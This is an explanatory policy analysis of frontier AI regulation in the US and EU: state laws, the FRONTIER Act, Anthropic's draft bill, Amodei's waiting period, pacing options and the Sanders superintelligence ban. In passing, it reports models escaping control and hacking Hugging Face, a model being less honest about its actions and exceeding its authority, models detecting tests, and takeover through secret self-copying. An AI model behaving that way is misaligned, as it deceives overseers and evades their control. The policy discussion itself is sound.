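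New York's RAISE Act can adapt faster than most such laws. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so officials may be able to add requirements without waiting for the legislature. But the state weakened the law's penalties before it took effect. The largest fines had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

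Illinois goes furthest in checking companies' claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the state's required audit as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. However, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, which may set no limit on AI-driven research. The audits also start late. If capability doubles every four months, it will double three times between December 2026 and the start of the audits.

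### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose all four laws are in force, and a large American company trains a model that exceeds every threshold, never offers it to anyone outside the company, and uses it to build its next model.

1. **Training.** No law requires the company to ask permission. Its published framework must already explain how it protects unreleased model weights and governs internal use, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. The EU excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market or enters service.
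2. **Internal use.** California requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains. Illinois requires similar summaries. The public report that California requires for a new model is not due, because no third party is getting access. Whether European duties apply is disputed.
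3. **Building the successor.** The state laws add nothing here. The company doesn't have to wait, and it doesn't have to report how much faster its research has become unless its own assessment treats this as a catastrophic risk.
4. **An escape.** If the model breaks out and causes a "critical safety incident", the company must report it to the states within the deadlines in the table. The Commission also claims authority if the escape affects the EU market.
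5. **Selling the successor.** The company must now publish a report about the new model in the states and meet the full European duties for it if it sells there. The older model can stay inside the company.

An intelligence explosion would happen at the third step. In the earlier example of halving design times, all the generations after the third arrive within a single three-month period, which could fall between two quarterly summaries. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders would not see even the ones that arrived in time.

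Europe's law might do more, depending on how courts read it. It defines a "provider" of a general-purpose model as someone who develops the model and places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under a narrow reading, the company in the example is not a provider because it never places its model on the market.

The broad reading relies on Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company's own models when it uses them for purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), if a developer builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market, and the internal exemption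 doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company that turned its unreleased model into an agent for its own researchers might therefore have to meet the full European duties.

I find the broad reading plausible, but it has two weaknesses for this example. The Act counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union", so it may not cover an agent that works solely for researchers in San Francisco. The Act also excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and a company could argue that this covers a model used only for AI research. The use that matters most for a singularity might then be the easiest to exempt. That argument would be harder to make if the model also wrote code for the company's products. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, finds that the Act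 leaves some uncertainty about general-purpose models that companies use only internally.

Gains in training efficiency also weaken the computing thresholds. At Genewein's low estimate for these gains, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched next year with about a third as many, which would put the new model below the American threshold. Frontier companies usually use such savings to train larger models, so they would remain covered, but a company a year behind them might not.

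### What a fine would cost

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. At that rate, 16 minutes of revenue would cover California's maximum fine for one violation, and 48 minutes would cover the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois. It would take dozens of violations for the fines to equal one day's revenue.

The European maximum is much larger. It depends on the previous year's turnover, so a fine on Anthropic in 2026 could reach 3 percent of the nearly $4.6 billion it took in during 2025. That is about $138 million, or a day and a half of revenue at the 2026 rate. If Anthropic takes in as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the maximum will rise to about $978 million in 2027. The maximum rises with revenue, but a year late, so it is a smaller share of current revenue when a company is growing this fast.

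Losing the European market could cost a company more than either fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU (an invented figure), a ban on all its models there would cost it $18 million a day, and the loss would exceed the $138 million fine after eight days. The threat of a ban is weaker when the company uses a model only for research, because that model earns nothing in Europe.

### Enforcement so far

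The accidents of summer 2026 gave the Commission its first cases. OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their models' attacks before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient.

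Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these accidents, because the models were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official agreed that the EU would not enforce the rules during testing, but argued that they become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. Even if the official is right, the Commission could enforce the rules only after a company had lost control of its model.

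The European Commission has begun to look at self-improvement. Its independent advisers held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine against either company had been announced by late November.

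The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It has since added 38 employees, Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports. If all 38 worked on safety, the office would have 78 safety staff, while Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees.

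There is less evidence for judging the American state laws. Those in New York and Illinois do not take effect until January 2027. California's has applied since January 2026, but the incident reports filed under it are also exempt from public records requests. The state's emergency office will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027.

### Too weak or too costly?

People who want stronger laws object that most of these duties only require companies to produce documents. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding European obligations rely on what companies declare about themselves. They want officials to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use every available measure, including fines and removal from the market.

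The objection is stronger against the state laws. Suppose a company tells California that its internal model has begun to improve itself faster than staff can follow. That report would give officials a valuable warning and would help a legislature or a court. But SB 53 would not let officials stop the work, or fine the company if it had followed its framework and reported honestly. The shutdown power that California has proposed would address this if it covered internal use.

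Business critics complain instead that each state adds another set of rules. Alston & Bird, a law firm, expects the Trump administration to challenge state laws to prevent such a patchwork, and Congress could also override them. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three frontier laws so similar that they amount to a national standard in practice. After an accident, a company could meet all three states' deadlines by following the strictest. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers to handle them.

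The complaint about a patchwork of laws is therefore weak against these three laws as they stand. It would be stronger if a dozen states each required a different audit. It is also stronger against state AI laws as a whole, which include Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination and narrower laws in Utah and Texas.

Enforcing the AI Act may strain the EU's relations with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring a similar threat. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement, which end by early February 2027, were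 likely to set the tone for years.

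## Bills in Congress to slow or block dangerous development

No American state law expressly lets an official stop a dangerous model, and the federal government had to use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Several proposals in Congress would create a power specifically for stopping dangerous models. They differ on how dangerous a model must be before the government can stop it, and on whether a judge must approve first. Most would also override state laws. An outline that Amodei published in November would go further by limiting how fast a company can use AI to build better AI.

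### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects ranging from fraud to teacher training. The sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules for the most capable models became a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

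Under both versions, companies must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, let outsiders check them, and report serious incidents. Many details changed between June and July. The table draws on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) for the June draft, and on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for the July bill.

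| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors, every six months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months; a yearly audit for smaller developers too |
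| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Federal overseer | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, for three years | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |

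The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is the emergency order. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. A licensed verifier that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
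3. To continue beyond that, the secretary must make a written finding. A final order expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington.

An order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and normally also covers models made by modifying the original's weights. It can restrict development and internal use as well as release, so it could interrupt the self-improvement loop. The June directive, by contrast, still let Anthropic's American employees use Mythos 5. A company that disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue in early 2026, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

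The conditions for an order are hard to meet. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so if a company's models tripled the speed of its research, the secretary would still have to connect that speed to a specific kind of disaster that was about to happen.

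Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face if it counted as a loss of control. An emergency order would have required evidence that something much worse was imminent. The AI-run botnet that Amodei warned of in September would easily do enough damage to qualify, but a company's lawyers could argue that a danger at least six months away is not imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools for closing gaps in a company's safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

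Two other provisions are weaker than they look. One requires verifiers to judge whether a company's safeguards are "acceptable", which the Act defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $300 billion in benefits could pass despite a 10 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $200 billion. The other provision lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not lower it to account for more efficient training.

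The Act would also restrain the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Act, if officials had acted against Fable 5 on that ground, they would have had to tell Anthropic why.

### The fight over state laws

The most disputed part of these bills is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Tech Times counts the June draft as Congress's third attempt to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed.

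Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, argues that fifty different state laws would make America fall behind China. Unions and safety groups disagree. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposes any attempt to restrict the states. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

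In the short run, little would be lost if the FRONTIER Act replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, and none of the three states has anything like its emergency order. But if a new danger appeared later and Congress did nothing, states could not respond by requiring new kinds of audit or report. It is less clear whether they could create a shutdown power like the one California has proposed, because the summary of the preemption clause doesn't mention orders to stop a model.

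An expiry date would limit this drawback. In the June draft, both the freeze on state laws and the new federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were negotiating a different bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that they might introduce it within a week. Five days later they were still debating its main terms, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan (2026), *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing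 for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would create a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Long before a disaster was imminent, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test its products. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and a company could point out that its rivals took no more care than it did. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups addressed this problem in a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) put online. They asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and federal minimum requirements that states could add to.

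Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

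These are roughly the same harms as in the FRONTIER Act. Under that act, the company must stop using the model at once and then try to get the order lifted, whereas Anthropic's draft lets it keep using the model until Commerce wins in court. If the case took three weeks, a company with very fast AI researchers might build the model's successor before the judge ruled. Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had switched off Anthropic's best models in June without explaining why. However, the FRONTIER Act addresses that problem by requiring reasons and allowing a prompt appeal.

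Shakeel Hashim of the AI newsletter Transformer objected to the court petition and to rules that let evaluators register themselves without meeting any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption clause, whose wording it called "not precise enough", but that change alone would not meet Hashim's objections.

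The table compares these proposals with Amodei's November outline. For the Senate draft, it also uses Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | The government, with a role for federal courts still under debate | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A public authority, under clear procedures |
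| When | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the government considers a model unsafe | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
| Who checks the companies | Verifiers licensed by the government | Government auditors | Evaluators who register themselves | An agency or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators |
| State laws | Overrides several kinds | Overrides some | Overrides several kinds | Leaves states largely free to be stricter |

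### Amodei's five principles

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) goes through the five principles that Amodei wants in a law on frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or an approved outside body tests models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block release, training or internal use.
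3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A waiting period.** A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. **Standards that rise with capability.** If a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safety and security, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

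Amodei also wants to keep ordinary civil liability, so a careless company would have to pay for damage it caused even if it had followed every AI rule. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), he would not rely on companies to regulate themselves because in AI, as in aviation and medicines, one careless company can endanger the public even if most others behave well.

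The second and fifth principles would let officials act earlier than the FRONTIER Act does, because neither requires an imminent catastrophe. The fourth principle is the new one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of it on itself, and the legal version would be at least four times as long.

Suppose a company needs a fixed number of days to build each new model and can't start until it is allowed to use the previous one. The number of generations in a year is then 365 divided by the sum of the building time and the wait.

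| Time to build each model | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 generations a year | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Cutting the building time from 120 days to 7 gives the company 17 times as many generations if there is no wait, but only a little over twice as many with a 90-day wait. So the wait slows a company most when its AI is speeding up research most, which is also when people have the least time to examine each model. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the wait would keep people active in development and give them time for longer safety tests.

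The example exaggerates the delay because the company's staff and older models could continue research during the wait. Suppose the newest model could build its successor in 30 days, while its predecessor would need 60. If the company puts the predecessor to work at once, the successor is finished just as a 60-day wait ends. The company then gets about six new models a year instead of four, although no model helps to build its immediate successor. The wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last.

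### Other ways to set the pace

Amodei's wait resembles one of four options that the AI Futures Project published in August. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the government could impose some form of pacing immediately with little preparation, though more would make it cheaper and more effective. They would start with the simplest option and move towards the harder ones, using either the second or the third but not both. Nobody has tried these rules on frontier companies, so the evasions in the last column are guesses based on each rule's design.

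| Option | What it limits | How someone would check | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary pause | All improvement in frontier capabilities, including those of unreleased models | Make the company use all its computing power to run models for outside users | Do research on hidden chips, or through a friendly "customer" |
| 2. Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70 percent for outside users and 25 percent for openly published safety work | Auditors inside the company; published code and results; tests of capability | Present capability research as safety work, or make models look weaker in tests |
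| 3. Age limit on models used for AI research | Use of models that finished training less than about nine months earlier | Inspect training dates and records of what each model does | Relabel research as product work, or pass off a retrained model as an old one |
| 4. Risk cap | The total risk a company may create, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month | Independent risk assessors | Choose lenient assessors and optimistic assumptions |

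The second option would leave at most 5 percent of a company's computing power for everything else, including training more capable models. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. Publication would discourage companies from using the safety share to improve their models' abilities, because rivals would get the improvements too. But if a company did so anyway, the advance would spread to the whole industry.

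Under the third option, a company could still use AI for research, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, including models that no outsider had seen. The nine-month wait is three times the longest that Amodei suggests. If each model took 30 days to build and the company waited nine months before using it to build the next, it would produce about 1.2 generations a year.

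Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be best if officials could run it well. It would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method, and would let development speed up when there was strong evidence of safety. But the example figure allows more risk than it appears to, because a company that ran a 1 percent risk every month would have an 11 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

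A limit on American companies alone could help China catch up. Freedom Bunker relays Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of models by the full 90 days, the delays could add up to nine months over three generations. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This would reduce the loss only to the extent that China's progress depends on copying.

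### Objections to waits and approvals

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed wait is too short. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". In the example above, a company that builds a model every 120 days without a wait produces three generations a year. If AI cut the building time to a week, the company could produce 5.4 generations a year even with a 60-day wait. Yoon's objection holds against a 60-day wait that the agency never extends. It is weaker against the whole plan, because officials could lengthen the wait or stop a model that lacked adequate safeguards, but they would have to be willing to use those powers against some of the country's most valuable companies.

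Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to support such a law. He points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted, the October draft, contained none of the measures Amodei now recommends. He finds it implausible that Anthropic wrote such a weak bill by accident. Amodei has since promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities. As a fair test, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

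Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to approving models one at a time. In their view, neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approval would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". METR's difficulty in measuring how fast Anthropic's models are improving supports this, as does Anthropic's admission that its models sometimes notice when they are being tested.

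Fathom's answer is to license competing verifiers and revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. That might work for common, limited accidents, from which regulators can learn, but it is much less reassuring for a disaster that happens once. The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. A fixed wait avoids this problem because it applies to every much more capable model, whether or not anyone has found a danger.

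Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, worries about rules that are too strict. He distinguishes between two kinds of recursion:

- **Weak recursion** occurs when a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself. Iron tools helped smiths make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways.
- **Strong recursion** occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

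Ball supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, as well as embedded evaluators, safety audits and disclosure of incidents. But he thinks that fear of strong recursion is leading people to treat the ordinary use of AI in research as inherently harmful. He accepts that weak recursion could soon make AI much more dangerous, but it could also produce new medicines and materials. Companies also need capable AI to monitor other AI and to do safety research.

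This is a powerful objection to a complete pause but a weaker one to Amodei's wait, which exempts safety testing and allows the use of older models. The wait sets a company back only a little while recursion is weak, but much more as recursion approaches the strong kind, which Ball also wants the law to prevent. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than its predecessor did, a company that goes without it for 90 days loses 15 days of progress. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the company loses 81 days.

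### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the November midterm elections and take control of Congress in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. By September, eleven bills from a combined package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor. That month, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on the package in December.

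Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says that a law is more likely under the new Congress but that Trump can still veto it. On 14 September he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republicans. Senators voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to keep state AI laws, but a vote for strict federal rules would be much harder to win.

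A bill might need to preempt state AI laws to win Republican support, and perhaps Trump's signature. His administration has already tried to discourage such laws by threatening to withhold broadband money. But preemption could lose the support of Democrats, unions and safety groups who want federal rules to be a minimum. Amodei has sided with them, saying that states should be "largely free to adopt stronger protections". If Republicans insist on preemption, Anthropic will have to decide whether to support a bill that denies states that freedom but contains the rest of his plan.

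## A ban on superintelligence

Companies could still build superintelligence under Amodei's waiting period or the FRONTIER Act, though more slowly or under supervision. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to forbid building it. In November, four nonprofits asked a California court to freeze frontier development.

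### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded xAI the same year.

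The Future of Life Institute organised a more demanding statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Sanders used both documents to argue for an earlier bill against new data centres, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

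Under the 2023 letter, companies could by default have resumed work after a six-month pause, but the ban proposed in the 2025 statement would remain until somebody showed that superintelligence was safe.

### The argument for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the best-known version of the argument for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no calories. A superintelligence could likewise pursue a goal its makers never intended, and people would be an obstacle to that goal.

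Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that tests can help, because they think researchers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over, while their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports a milder version of this claim, since GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority.

The third part of the argument is that stopping late may be impossible. thezvi distinguishes a visible AI takeover from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. That point could come well before a visible takeover, for example if a system had secretly copied itself to computers its makers didn't control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) therefore urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

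In November 2026, Paul Christiano called for AI companies to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. His call carried particular weight because he helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. According to thezvi, he predicted that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

The step from "nobody knows how to control it" to "everyone dies" is the hardest to defend, because not knowing a system's goals doesn't show that they will be lethal. But someone who puts the risk at only one in ten can still support a ban if stopping later would be impossible.

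### What the bill would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senate bill S. 5493) would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that "advanced" means any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold, while the one in California and New York is ten times higher.

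The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

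The pause has no fixed end date, so a president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. A president who disliked it could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition released with the bill requires a system to exceed human performance across "most" domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

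The first wording would have counted artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that equals human reasoning, as superintelligence, but the second would not. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president said the model could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the first wording would have made Astra illegal.

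Neither wording specifies which people a system has to beat. Suppose a model takes tests on 100 cognitive tasks. It does at least as well as a typical adult on 80 tasks and better on 65. It does at least as well as a leading specialist on 25 and better on 10. The table treats 40 tasks as "a broad range".

| Definition | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with a leading specialist |
|---|---|---|
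| Early September: matches or exceeds on at least 40 tasks | 80 tasks, so banned | 25 tasks, so legal |
| 23 September: exceeds on more than 50 tasks | 65 tasks, so banned | 10 tasks, so legal |

In this example, the choice of human matters more than the change of wording. Existing models probably don't beat specialists across most domains, since Naam found that they succeed reliably only on short pieces of real work at OpenAI and Google. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic believes he and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody has verified the proof, and even a correct one would show excellence in only one domain.

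### The ban on precursors

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. This part could affect existing models immediately:

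- **Automating or greatly accelerating AI research.** Lawyers could argue about whether the speedup that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly", but "automate" has no such qualifier, and Claude already leads some of the company's research.
- **Getting around restrictions to hack into computers.** OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face.
- **Deceiving humans.** OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra less honest with users about what it had done.
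- **Modifying its own functions.** On a broad reading, this covers an agent that can rewrite its own instructions or tools.
- **Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.** Companies already test for this ability, but the bill's word is "uplift", and how much help counts is open to argument.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would not pause a program that only reads X-rays, but its precursor ban could make today's leading models illegal. Because that ban covers possession, it might also apply to someone who had downloaded an open-source model with one of the traits.

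The sponsors can reply that a ban limited to finished superintelligence would take effect too late, because if one trait reliably leads to the next, the law has to stop the sequence early. A shorter list of traits would fit this argument better. Automating AI research leads directly to more capable AI, but a model can deceive a user without being on the way to superintelligence.

### Proving a breach before the system exists

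A prosecutor would have to show what a system could do and what the accused knew. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an executive who knew of a serious risk and ignored it could be guilty. Companies have already supplied evidence that a prosecutor could quote, such as Anthropic's warning to investors about accelerated progress. Companies might respond by measuring less and writing less down, though compulsory testing by the new department would reduce that temptation.

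The pause would be easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 290,000 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a company would need nearly 10,000 of them to finish in a month. An inspector could compare the company's chip purchases, electricity bills and training logs with its submitted plans. During a long run, the inspector could also test saved copies of the model and stop the training when a banned trait first appeared.

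These checks would be much less effective against self-improvement. A hundred experiments of 10²³ operations each use as much computing power as one run at the threshold, but each falls far below it, and together their results could make the next model much better. Tests of ability are also less precise than chip counts, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows.

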